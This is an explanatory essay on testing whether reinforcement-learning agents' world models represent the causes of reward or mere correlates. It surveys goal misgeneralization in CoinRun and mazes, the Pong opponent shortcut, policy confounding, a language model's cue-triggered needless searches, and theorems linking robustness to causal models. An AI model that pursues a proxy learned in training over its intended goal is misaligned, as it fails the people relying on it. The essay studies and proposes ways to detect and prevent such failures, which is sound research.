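# Testing Whether an Agent's Internal World Model Encodes Causes or Mere Correlates

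## What it means for an agent to represent a cause

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a neural network, by giving it a numerical reward when it does well at a task. The training algorithm adjusts the network so that rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent, but this does not determine which feature of its surroundings the network responds to. Suppose an agent plays a simple video game in which a coin always lies at the right-hand end of the level. After enough practice, it jumps the obstacles, runs right and collects the coin every time. The network may have learned to locate the coin and head for it, or to head for the right-hand end and ignore the coin. Either would earn full reward, so the score does not show which one it learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained such an agent and then moved the coin.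 The agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this failure goal misgeneralization, meaning that in a new setting an agent competently pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

An agent's behaviour in new settings and its network's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it runs, both provide evidence about what the agent has learned to track. Some of these activations may represent features of the environment and how those features change, and together they make up the agent's world model. The question is whether they represent what causes the reward or something that only correlated with it in training.

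### Causes, correlates and interventions

Statisticians define "what brings about the reward" precisely with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means a direct effect. If a path of arrows, followed tail to head, leads from X to Y, then X is an ancestor of Y, and people often call X a cause of Y (Greenland and Pearl, 2017, *Causal Diagrams*). An effect is direct only relative to the diagram, which may omit intermediate steps.

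The arrows get their meaning from interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an intervention on a variable as setting its value by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. In its gas grill example, someone pours in kerosene and lights it, which sets the flame regardless of the gas supply. This changes how the meat cooks but not the position of the gas knob. An environment intervention sets a variable in the world around an agent, for example by moving a coin. Setting X to x is usually written do(X = x), to distinguish it from observing that X = x.

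In an invented example, an agent stands in the middle of a corridor. Before each episode (one run of the task), a program draws the left or right end with equal probability and places a coin there. It also lights a lamp, at the drawn end in 95% of episodes and at the opposite end in the other 5%. The agent sees both the coin and the lamp, walks to one end, and gets a reward of 1 if the coin is there and 0 if it is not. C is the coin's end and S is the lit end. In the causal graph, arrows run from the draw to C and S, and from C and the agent's walk to the reward, but there is no arrow from S to the reward.

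Now let the agent walk right in every episode, whatever it sees. In those episodes where the lamp happens to be lit on the right, the coin is there too 95% of the time. If an experimenter instead switches the lamp to the right in every episode, the coin still lies wherever the draw put it:

- P(reward = 1 | S = right) = 0.95
- P(reward = 1 | do(S = right)) = 0.5

For the coin, both figures are 1. The lamp's two figures differ because of confounding, an association that comes from a shared source rather than from an effect. Here the shared source is the draw, which affects both the lamp and the coin, and the coin affects the reward.

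The causes of an objective, then, are the environment variables that are ancestors of the reward, such as the coin, and a correlate is a variable like the lamp, which accompanied the reward but does not change it when set from outside. There is a catch. If the agent follows the lamp, moving the lamp changes where the agent walks, and through the walk it changes the reward. The lamp would become an ancestor of the reward by way of the agent's own habits. To find the causes of the objective one therefore leaves out the arrows that lead into the agent's action, which is why the calculation above held the walk fixed. (In finely balanced cases an ancestor may also have no net effect, because two paths cancel.)

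### Two meanings of "causal"

Researchers use the phrase "causal world model" for two things. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, apply it when an internal state that models the world affects the network's output. One of their examples is a neuron whose activation followed the reviewer's sentiment in a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Holding the neuron at zero made the network's text negative, and holding it at one made the text positive. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, use the phrase for a model of how the variables in the environment affect one another, which could be used to work out the result of intervening on them. The sentiment neuron is causal in Li and colleagues' sense, but the experiment does not show that the network models what makes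 reviewers happy or angry.

The internal state may or may not affect the action, and the thing it represents may or may not affect the reward, which gives four cases in the corridor. In the table, "overwriting" means replacing part of the network's internal state while it runs (an activation intervention).

| | The action depends on the state | The action does not depend on the state |
|---|---|---|
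| **The state stands for the coin (a cause)** | The agent walks to the coin. Overwriting "right" with "left" sends it left. | The coin's position is there to read in the activations. Overwriting it has no effect on the walk. |
| **The state stands for the lamp (a correlate)** | The agent walks to the lamp. Overwriting "right" with "left" sends it left. | The lamp's position is there to read in the activations. Overwriting it has no effect on the walk. |

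The two cells under "depends" describe the same experimental result. If overwriting a state makes the agent turn round, the experimenter has shown that the agent's behaviour depends on that state, but not that the agent has learned the cause of its reward. Ordinary training episodes will rarely expose a mistaken conclusion either, because a state that follows the lamp agrees with the coin in 95 episodes out of 100.

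### Present, used and structurally modelled

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) traces the difference between the table's columns through philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. In the most permissive usage it describes, an internal state represents whatever it statistically depends on, so heart rate represents excitement, and effects represent their causes just as causes represent their effects. This usage is too loose for the corridor, because it counts a state driven only by the lamp as representing the coin. Such a state carries about 0.71 of the one bit needed to specify which end the coin is at.

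Under stricter usages, the information must also matter to the system's goals, or come in a format that later stages could process, such as one that a weighted sum can extract. Under the strictest, the state must have a causal role in the system. Baker and colleagues point out that even successful decoding cannot establish this, because a network can contain relevant information in a convenient format without using it.

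A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen variable, such as the coin's position, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, that is evidence that the activations contain the information. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another and measures the change in output, which is evidence about whether the network uses the information in that activation.

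An agent can represent a state and use it without modeling how things affect one another. The rule "walk to wherever the coin is" needs only the coin's position. A network that encoded the causal structure of the corridor would also encode what happens when somebody moves the lamp, which the training episodes alone do not show. The coin and lamp would agree in 95% of episodes if a shared draw placed both objects, if the coin's position controlled the lamp's, or if the lamp's position controlled the coin's. These possibilities differ only under intervention. If somebody moved the lamp to the left by hand, the coin would be on the left 95% of the time if the lamp controlled it, and still half the time otherwise. Richens and Everitt note that the joint distribution of two variables does not usually identify which one causes the other. They also prove, under assumptions that need separate treatment,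 that an agent able to adapt to enough interventions must have learned a causal model.

For claims about structure inside the network, researchers use causal abstraction. A simpler causal model is an abstraction of the network when matching interventions on both have matching effects. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests that this relation can also determine what an internal state is about, because the state inherits its content from the variable whose role it plays in the simpler model. However, the simpler model describes how the network calculates an action from its input. "Find the lit end, then walk there" is as legitimate a model as "find the coin, then walk there", and a perfect match with the lit-end model would not show whether lamps produce reward.

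### Correlates as evidence

A well-trained agent should not ignore everything that is not a cause, because it has to act on effects to use its camera at all. The agent in the corridor has no direct access to the coin. It receives an image in which the yellow pixels are only an effect of the coin, and colouring a pixel yellow does not put a coin in the corridor. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) treats input data in general this way, as the product of the variables to be predicted and of other, unobserved factors.

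Some correlates that are neither causes nor effects are also useful. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) give the example of tides and moonlight, which vary together because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the night. Statisticians would call the correlation spurious, but it is stable, and a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might do fairly well.

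An agent that relies on a correlate instead of a cause can fail when its situation breaks the correlation. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) describes a system that learns to drive by imitating recordings in which the car's own brake light is visible. The light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so it predicts braking very well, and a learner that copies this regularity will brake only when it sees the light. But the light is an effect of braking, so switching it on by hand would not make a driver brake more often.

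A coin-coloured pixel differs from the lamp because it moves when an experimenter moves the coin, while the lamp stays where it is. Whether following the lamp is an error depends on what else the agent can see. When the coin is hidden behind a screen, walking to the lamp wins 95% of episodes, and no other policy does better. The lamp adds nothing if the coin is in plain view, since the coin's position already determines which walk wins. The revealing episodes are those in which the coin is visible at one end and the lamp is lit at the other. This fits the criterion in *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, that relying on a correlated feature becomes harmful once that feature alone triggers the prediction when the object is absent.

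### Belief and pursuit

Evidence about what an agent believes is not automatically evidence about what it pursues, or vice versa. "Belief" here is shorthand for what an agent's internal states represent about its surroundings, and "pursuit" for the outcome it steers towards across different settings. If the agent walks away from a visible coin towards the lamp, its network may never have registered the coin, or the agent may have registered the coin and gone to the lamp anyway.

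Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network trained to reach a piece of cheese that was always near the top right-hand corner of the maze during training. In a layer about halfway through the network, they found eleven channels, out of 128, whose activations tracked the cheese wherever it was. Yet in some mazes the network passed up the cheese and headed for the corner, so finding these channels was not enough to predict where it would go. Behaviour alone can also mislead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent navigating a grid may miss its goal and still be acting sensibly given a mistaken picture of the environment.

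*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates belief, preference and the mechanism that turns them into action. It estimates how much expected value an agent loses through its choice of action, judged by the agent's own inferred preferences, and divides that loss into two parts. One part comes from uncertainty about the state of the world. The other, the belief-action gap, comes from choosing a worse action than the agent's belief supports. In the corridor, an agent's activations might encode a 0.9 probability that the coin is on the right, and the agent might value reaching the coin at 1 and missing it at 0. If it walks left, its expected value is 0.1. Walking right would have an expected value of 0.9, so the belief-action gap is 0.8. Certainty about the coin's location would raise the best achievable expected value from 0.9 to 1, so uncertainty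 accounts for the remaining 0.1 of the loss.

The result depends heavily on the agent's preferences. If the agent values reaching the lamp, and its activations correctly place the lamp on the left, the same walk has no gap. Okcu and colleagues infer preferences from the agent's choices, so an agent that reliably walks to lamps would tend to be classified as preferring lamps. That is a fair description of what it pursues, but it leaves open what the agent represents about coins. In their experiments, a language model moved through a grid described in text, and information about the state was often more reliable inside the model than in its behaviour. In three cases of walking into a wall, the model correctly reported that the way was blocked and chose that direction anyway. They add that such measurements do not by themselves identify why a given failure happened.

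### What counts as a world model

There is no agreed definition of a world model, as Shanghai AI Laboratory's *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) acknowledges before offering its own. The most testable proposal for present purposes is that of Li and colleagues. They treat the environment as a world W, which a camera or some other observation function α turns into the network's input. The early layers f₁ turn that input into activations. The activations contain a world model M if a simple function g, applied to them, gives the same answer as a simple description φ of the world itself:

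g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w) for every state w of the world.

In the corridor, φ(w) might be "left" or "right" depending on which end is lit, and g might be a weighted sum of activations that yields the same word. The restriction to simple functions matters because a complex g could compute the answer by itself and would reveal little about the network.

Li and colleagues then add conditions to exclude trivial cases. The model is "learned" if no comparably simple function could read M straight from the input, and "emergent" if none could read it from the output. It is "causal" if M predicts some varying aspect of the output. A network that always walks to the lamp meets the causal condition. Its model is not emergent, because anyone who sees where the agent walks knows which end is lit, and it may not be learned if one bright patch of pixels shows where the lamp is. None of the conditions requires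 M to describe a cause of the reward. Li and colleagues also consider only states of the world and leave the effects of actions to future work.

Other uses of "world model" are looser or emphasise something else. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, counts any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. A record of the lamp's position qualifies under this definition, which includes no check for triviality. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) raises the question of whether to judge a world model by its fidelity to reality or by its usefulness for the system's goals. For usefulness in training, the lamp scores 0.95 and the coin scores 1.

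The Shanghai definition describes a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world passes from one state to the next, built with limited computing resources. A mere record of which end is lit would not meet this definition. *General agents contain world models* (2025) also uses the term to mean a predictive model of the environment, which it recovers from the agent's choices rather than its activations. This kind of prediction comes closer to causal knowledge because it covers the effects of the agent's own actions. Those actions are interventions, but they include only the interventions the agent is able to make. An agent with no access to the lamp's switch could correctly predict the outcome of its every step and still encode nothing about what moving the lamp would do.

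## Building inputs that separate the cause from the correlate

To find out what an agent tracks, a tester first writes down the rival hypotheses and the action each one predicts, then looks for inputs on which the predictions differ. The agent in the corridor may be walking to the coin or to the lamp. Each object has two possible positions, which gives four cells:

| Coin | Lamp | Share of training episodes | An agent that follows the coin | An agent that follows the lamp |
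|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | 47.5% | walks left | walks left |
| left | right | 2.5% | walks left | walks right |
| right | left | 2.5% | walks right | walks left |
| right | right | 47.5% | walks right | walks right |

If the tester uses only the cells in which the coin and lamp agree, both hypotheses predict the same walk, so whatever the agent does is equally probable under either. A tester who starts at even odds will still be at even odds after a million episodes. Looking inside the network does not help, because in these episodes any state that matches the coin's position also matches the lamp's.

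A single episode from the other two cells is worth more. If an agent carries out its rule 90% of the time, a walk to the lamp and away from the coin is nine times as probable under the lamp hypothesis. Three such walks in independent episodes shift the odds to 729 to 1. (The episodes have to differ in something, such as the lighting, because a network without randomness gives the same output every time it receives the same image.)

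### Why conflict alone is not enough

In crossed inputs, the cause and the correlate vary independently. In the corridor, this means using all four cells equally often. Testing only on the two cells in which the lamp is opposite the coin is not enough, because each object's position still reveals the other's.

An agent might walk right in 99% of episodes when both objects are on the right, 80% when only the lamp is there, 20% when only the coin is there, and 1% when neither is. Averaged over the coin's positions, moving the lamp from left to right raises the share of rightward walks from 10.5% to 89.5%, an effect of 79 percentage points. Moving the coin has an effect of 19 points. The agent mostly follows the lamp but gives the coin some weight.

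A tester who saw only the disagreeing cells would have the figures 80% and 20%. The 60-point difference is the lamp's effect minus the coin's. An agent that ignored the coin and walked to the lamp 80% of the time would produce the same figures, so conflicting inputs can show which object has the stronger effect but not how strong each effect is. They are a bigger problem for a probe, which could report the coin's position perfectly by decoding the lamp's position and reversing it.

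Using only one of the disagreeing cells is even worse. If the coin is on the right, the lamp is on the left and the agent walks left, it may be following the lamp or may just tend to go left.

### CoinRun and the mazes

Langosco and colleagues ran the best-known early tests of this kind. In CoinRun, the platform game in which the agent ran past the coin, the coin was worth 10 points and nothing else earned any. No training level separated it from the wall at the right-hand end. In the test levels the coin lay at a random reachable spot. Since an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, they also calculated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the real coin somewhat less often than this baseline predicted, so the coin's position probably still had a little influence. When they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels,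 the agent went for it far more reliably. (Whether the original network registers the coin it runs past is a question for probes.)

In their first maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the top right-hand corner, and the agent then went there even when the cheese was elsewhere. Mini and colleagues later investigated this behaviour inside the network. Langosco and colleagues also varied the cheese's position during training within a region near the corner, increasing the region's size from 1 to 16. Larger regions helped, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

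The second maze experiment separated the colour and shape of a single object. The agent trained on a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. The training reward does not determine which choice is correct, because the rewarded object was always both yellow and a diagonal line. The result shows how the agent generalizes, and choosing the gem is an error only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

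The preference for colour does not carry over to other agents either. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects with particular colours and shapes, then tested each agent for 100 episodes on each of the 276 possible pairings of 24 objects. In their mazes, shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. The choices were also fairly coherent. A single score for each object was enough to predict, for 89.7% of held-out pairings, which object an agent would choose more often. A tester therefore cannot assume which feature a network will favour, but can expect its preference to be stable enough to measure.

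### How many separating inputs training needs

Exceptions in 2% of levels were enough to prevent the problem in CoinRun. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied whether a small share of exceptions is always enough. They call a level "distinguishing" if some policy that is optimal for a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner, is not optimal for the true goal. In the corridor, these are the episodes in which the lamp and coin disagree.

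Standard training maximizes average reward. In the corridor, following the lamp lowers that average by only 0.05, so training that stops within 0.05 of the best possible score may produce an agent that follows the lamp. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that when the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the tolerated shortfall, some policy that fully pursues the proxy counts as good enough.

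Their alternative is to minimize worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the reward an agent earns and the most it could have earned. An adversary chooses the levels that maximize this gap, and the agent trains on those. Against an agent that follows the lamp, the adversary would choose only disagreeing episodes, and the agent's expected regret would rise from 0.05 to 1. A second theorem guarantees that if a policy's worst-case regret is within some tolerance of the smallest achievable, its reward is within the same tolerance of the best possible on whatever mix of the available levels it later meets.

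In practice the adversary is imperfect. The experiments used three small grid worlds and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Standard training needed a share of about 10% to succeed when the proxy was a corner of the maze and in a task with keys and chests, but only 1% when the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some succeeded at lower shares. The most flexible adversary worked at every non-zero share tested when it was given the true maximum reward for each level, but that maximum is usually unknown. When the same adversary had to estimate it from the agent's best past attempts, it did worse than standard training in the keys and chests task, where the agent rarely gets a high reward in a distinguishing level by chance.

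The method also requires a correct reward signal in the unusual levels, but it doesn't require anyone to name the proxy beforehand. This is an advantage over the four-cell design, which can only cross features that the tester has thought of.

### A correlate nobody planned: Pong

Langosco and colleagues deliberately built correlates into their training levels, but the Atari game Pong already had one. The computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so a player could locate the ball by watching the opponent. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) gives a hint of this in agents trained on a home-made version of Pong. Against an opponent that tracked the ball constantly, agents often won with the full 21 points after about 6,000 rounds of training. When the opponent instead moved at random whenever the ball travelled away from it, the baseline agent never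 got above 15 points in 10,000 rounds.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found the shortcut by training an agent whose decisions they could read as a tree of simple comparisons. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball, whose height had a correlation of 0.996 with that of the opponent's paddle. When the researchers hid the opponent, which kept playing invisibly, the scores of ordinary deep networks fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's decision, had not revealed the shortcut, because they marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a network playing the game properly.

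Hiding the opponent removes the correlate but also produces a screen unlike any in training. A second version of the game, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025), avoids this problem. Whenever the ball is heading for the agent, the program overwrites the opponent's vertical position in the game's memory with its previous value. The opponent stays visible but stops moving, so its height no longer indicates the ball's height when the agent needs to know it. This version is closer to a crossed input, and it also lowers the agents' scores.

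The same correlation can also mislead researchers. Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, wrote a program to work out the rules of Atari games from recorded play. In Pong, it set the paddle's speed equal to the ball's vertical speed, because that formula fitted nearly all the recording and was simpler than the real rule. They suggest changing the ball's speed directly and checking whether the rule for the paddle changes with it.

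### Correlations the agent makes itself

An agent's own habits can sometimes create a correlate that isn't part of the environment's design. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023), in *Bad Habits*, call this policy confounding. In one of their grid worlds, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must then reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The agent can remember the signal, but once it has settled on one route for green and another for purple, it can infer the signal from its location and stop using the memory. It then fails when a patch of ice pushes it from one route to the other.

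They define the phenomenon with the do-operator. Let Φ(s) be the part of the situation s that the agent's representation keeps, here its location, and let a be its action. The policy π confounds the representation if, for some situation and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same kind of mismatch holds for what happens next. On the left is the reward in situations that the agent reaches by its own habits. On the right, someone has put the agent there, and everything that Φ leaves out can take any value. An agent that walks to the green goal by habit always gets +1. If someone sets it down there, it gets +1 or −1, depending on a signal it no longer takes into account.

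Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, calculated how such a correlation grows as an agent gets better at its task. The agent must collect a key at one end of a short passage and open a door at the other. When it moves at random, it has the key 83.2% of the time that it is next to the door. When it makes the best move 90% of the time, the figure rises to 99.9%, so being next to the door is a nearly perfect proxy for having the key.

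The choice of training algorithm affects the risk that an agent learns a correlate instead of the cause. Suau and colleagues compared PPO, which learns only from episodes played by the current policy, with DQN, which also learns from a store of older ones. PPO failed in the altered versions of all three worlds they tried. DQN succeeded when it stored 100,000 steps of experience, but got worse in the ice world with only 10,000. Replacing 20% of the agent's actions with random ones made PPO succeed in the ice world, but random actions were not always enough in the passage with the key.

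A tester has to measure the correlates in episodes that the trained agent itself played, because the program that generates the training episodes does not reveal all of them. Suppose the corridor's coin were visible only from the starting point. After a few steps, any agent that had set off towards the coin would be in the half of the corridor that predicts which end the coin is at. To vary the two independently, the tester would have to move the agent into the other half partway through the walk.

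### Searches that leave the answer unchanged

Language models can learn the same kind of shortcut, and the usual way of grading them can miss it. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model, to answer questions using a web search tool and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which searching is useful, and 500 mathematical ones, for which running code is useful. They rewarded the model for correct final answers. In each training run, they attached one irrelevant cue to every question of one kind. Three cues suggested searching: a tag resembling an entry in a web index, a tag reading "reference", and an instruction to put the final answer inside special markers.

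For the test they took mathematical questions and asked each one with and without the cue. Some came from DeepMath, the source of the training questions, and some from GSM8K, a separate set of school problems. These are the results for models trained with a search cue on the factual questions, in per cent:

| Cue | Test set | Search rate, with / without cue | Correct answers, with / without cue |
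|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | GSM8K | 40.1 / 0.9 | 83.0 / 84.4 |
| Web-index tag | DeepMath | 22.6 / 2.7 | 53.4 / 54.0 |
| Reference tag | GSM8K | 21.3 / 1.2 | 86.4 / 89.2 |
| Reference tag | DeepMath | 9.5 / 1.8 | 56.4 / 57.8 |
| Answer markers | GSM8K | 9.5 / 0.0 | 81.6 / 93.4 |
| Answer markers | DeepMath | 23.4 / 1.7 | 48.8 / 57.4 |

The web-index tag raised the search rate on GSM8K by 39.2 percentage points. The cues had an effect of at most 0.4 points on the untrained model and at most 1.8 points on a model trained without them.

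Accuracy doesn't reliably show whether a model is using the shortcut. The largest increase in searching came with a loss of only 1.4 points in accuracy, while a 9.5-point increase in searching came with a loss of 11.8 points. The probability of a correct answer is the chance that the model picks each tool times its chance of success with that tool, summed over all tools. If the model can run a pointless search, ignore the result and still solve the problem, its chance of success is about the same with or without the search, so accuracy barely changes however often it searches. For the same reason, rewarding correct answers during training does little to remove the habit. Detecting the shortcut requires recording which tool the model picks.

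Cues that suggested programming, such as the header of a Python notebook, had a different effect. Yang and colleagues attached them to the mathematical training questions and measured how often the model made needless Python calls on factual ones. On factual questions like those in training, two of the three cues changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The third raised it by 5.2 points, but the same cue raised it by 4.1 points in a model that had never trained with it. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to competence, because the model had not learned a useful Python habit for the cue to trigger. During training, accuracy on held-out factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

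To check whether the programming cues were simply weaker, the researchers swapped the cues. Programming cues attached to the factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search well. Search cues attached to the mathematical questions produced no meaningful increase in Python calls. A strong shortcut therefore appeared only when the model had learned the task and the cue's meaning suited the tool. However, the model learned search well and Python poorly in every case, so some other difference between the tools could be responsible. Each condition also had only one training run.

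The shortcut also depended on how consistently the cue went with factual questions. With the answer markers, the extra searching on DeepMath was 21.7 points when the pairing was perfect, 11.7 when it held for 80% of the cued examples, and zero when it held for 70%. Making a fifth of the cued examples exceptions was therefore not enough to remove the shortcut, and the share needed was much higher than in CoinRun or the grid worlds.

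Finally, they added a second reward that subtracted 0.5 points for every tool call that another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged unnecessary. The cue's effect on searching fell to 0.3 points or less, with no general loss of accuracy. Searches on mathematical questions almost disappeared with or without the cue. This is the right behaviour for these questions, but it could also mean that the model had become less likely to search on any question.

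### How this step goes wrong

The list of hypotheses may be incomplete. Suppose a fan hums at the coin's end of the corridor, and the test program moves the fan whenever it moves the coin. An agent that follows the hum will behave like one that follows the coin in all four cells. Langosco and colleagues had a similar problem in CoinRun, where "run right" and "run to the wall at the end" fit the first results equally well. They made the end wall permeable, and the agent kept going through it all 114 times it reached it. But the network's estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall, so the part that chooses actions and the part that predicts reward had learned different correlates.

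Fully crossing three two-valued features takes eight cells, and crossing ten takes 1,024, so a tester has to choose which features to cross. Candidates can also come from earlier training tasks. Brown and Young trained some agents on one goal and then on another, and the agents still valued features of the first goal after the second stage.

The crossed inputs may also be so strange that the agent stops functioning. An agent that freezes in the middle of the corridor gets the same reward, 0, as one that walks to the lamp, so the tester should record where the agent went as well as its score. Brown and Young did this by counting "reached neither object" as a separate outcome. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal criterion that compares how probable the agent's path is under a range of policies that seek some reward and under a range of arbitrary policies. In a small grid world, they calculated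 a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments. The criterion also requires the reward to be low, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that it does not formally specify how low.

A less obvious mistake is to conclude that an agent learned the wrong goal when it has only lost a skill. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that a lower score in a modified game does not prove that the agent had learned a shortcut, since the new version may be harder. They therefore concentrated on simplified games, such as a road-crossing game in which all the cars have stopped. As a control, 128 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a modified version. People coped with the simplified games, while the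 agents' scores dropped sharply.

This rules out the explanation that the games had become harder for people. It does not show that the networks could still process the screen correctly, because a change of colour that a person hardly notices may disrupt a network whatever its goal. Delfosse and colleagues showed that Pong was still winnable with the opponent hidden, since an agent trained without any information about the opponent could play that version. This does not establish whether the original agent's skills survived the change. In the corridor, a tester could repaint the walls while keeping the coin and lamp together. If the agent still walks briskly to their shared end, and walks to the lamp once the two are apart, unfamiliar scenery is a poor explanation for its choice.

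## What an agent's behaviour proves about its causal knowledge

Crossed inputs can show that an agent follows the coin, but an agent can follow a visible coin without knowing how the coin got there. A harder test would change how the corridor works and check whether the agent still chooses well. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of interventions on its environment has learned an approximate causal model of everything that influences its reward.

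### The theorem and its assumptions

Regret here is how much worse the agent does than the best policy for the altered environment. The alterations are "local" interventions, which change a variable by a rule that ignores the values of all other variables. Putting the coin on the left or swapping it to the opposite end is local, but putting it wherever the lamp is dark is not. Local rules are well defined for any causal graph, whereas a rule that makes the coin depend on the lamp would create a loop if the lamp already depended on the coin. The theorem also covers mixtures, such as moving the coin to the left with probability 0.3 and otherwise leaving it alone, and it counts hiding some of the agent's inputs as an intervention.

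Let δ be the agent's largest regret under any of these mixtures. From the agent's choices alone, an experimenter can then estimate how each variable upstream of the reward depends on its direct causes, with an error of at most

|P′(v | pa) − P(v | pa)| ≤ γ(δ).

Here P is the true probability that a variable has the value v when its direct causes have the values pa, and P′ is the estimate. The bound γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero and grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. An optimal agent's behaviour therefore reveals the exact causal model, while the behaviour of an agent with some regret reveals a graph that may lack arrows for weak effects but contains no false ones. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

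The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The agent knows which intervention has taken place and adapts without retraining. This makes its task easier. An agent that can cope without the information could simply ignore it, so the theorem covers that agent too.
- The agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that matter to its reward. The corridor satisfies this if the whole walk counts as one decision, because walking does not move the coin.
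- No single policy is best for every probability distribution over the environment. The ordinary corridor fails this condition, because "walk to the coin" is always the best policy when the coin is in view.
- The result holds for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are finely balanced, such as one in which a variable changes the spread of the reward but not its average.
- The experimenter knows the reward function and has a complete list of the relevant variables, including any common causes.

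### Working out a probability from the agent's choices

To apply the theorem to the corridor, the experimenter has to put both objects behind a screen. Suppose that the draw is also loaded, so that it places the coin on the left with a probability p that the experimenter does not know. The agent has trained in this corridor. The experimenter now tells it that with probability q somebody will force the coin to the left, and that otherwise the coin will fall naturally. The coin is then on the left with probability

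q + (1 − q)p,

and the agent should walk left if this is more than 0.5.

The experimenter tries different values of q. The agent walks right when q is low and left when q is high, and switches at q = 0.375. If the agent is optimal, both ends must be equally good at that point:

0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p = 0.2.

The experimenter has found out how often the coin naturally lands on the left without ever seeing where it landed.

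The same measurement can show which variables affect which. If the experimenter lights the lamp on the left by hand, repeats the procedure, and finds that the agent still switches at 0.375, then moving the lamp does not affect the coin. If the lamp controlled the coin, so that the coin appeared at the lit end 95% of the time, the agent would walk left even at q = 0. To make it switch, the experimenter would have to force the coin to the right instead, with a probability of about 0.47. In a larger environment, the experimenter changes one variable at a time and holds all the others fixed, so that only a direct cause makes a difference.

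The estimate of p is less precise if the agent's choices are not quite optimal. An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 might switch anywhere between q = 0.344 and q = 0.406, which would give estimates of p from 0.24 down to 0.16. Doubling the permitted regret to 0.1 roughly doubles the width of the range of estimates, which then runs from 0.27 down to 0.11.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables. They calculated the agents' policies instead of training networks, and had each agent choose at random whenever its regret limit allowed either decision. Even when the limit was 30% of the difference in expected reward between the two decisions, the method recovered the correct causal structure about 90% of the time.

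The recovered model also includes correlates that affect the reward only through what the agent sees. A robust agent that can see the lamp but not the coin has to know how reliable the lamp is as a sign of the coin, and how an intervention would change that.

### Agents that change their surroundings

Most agents affect their environment. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove that robust agents must have learned a causal model in this case too. A workshop version, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), gives an example. An agent earns a reward of 1 for matching a hidden variable A, which may depend on another variable B, and the agent's decision affects B. The experimenter holds B at 0 and forces A to 1 in a growing share of cases. The agent's best choice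 changes when the share of unforced cases falls to 5/7, so the natural probability that A is 0 must be 0.5 ÷ 5/7 = 0.7. A similar measurement with B held at 1 gives a probability of 0.1. Because the two probabilities differ, B is a cause of A.

However, this method requires more prior knowledge. In the workshop version, the experimenter must already know which variables the decision directly affects, and with what probabilities. The method recovers the rest of the graph but cannot discover the immediate effects of the agent's own actions. It also requires an optimal agent. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), a shorter paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan, describes the extension to agents with some regret as work in progress.

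### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goal. The agent sees the whole state of a finite environment in which it can get from any state to any other. It must achieve sequences of subgoals, and its failure rate δ measures how far its chance of success falls short of the best possible. If δ = 0.1, it succeeds at least 90% as often as an optimal agent.

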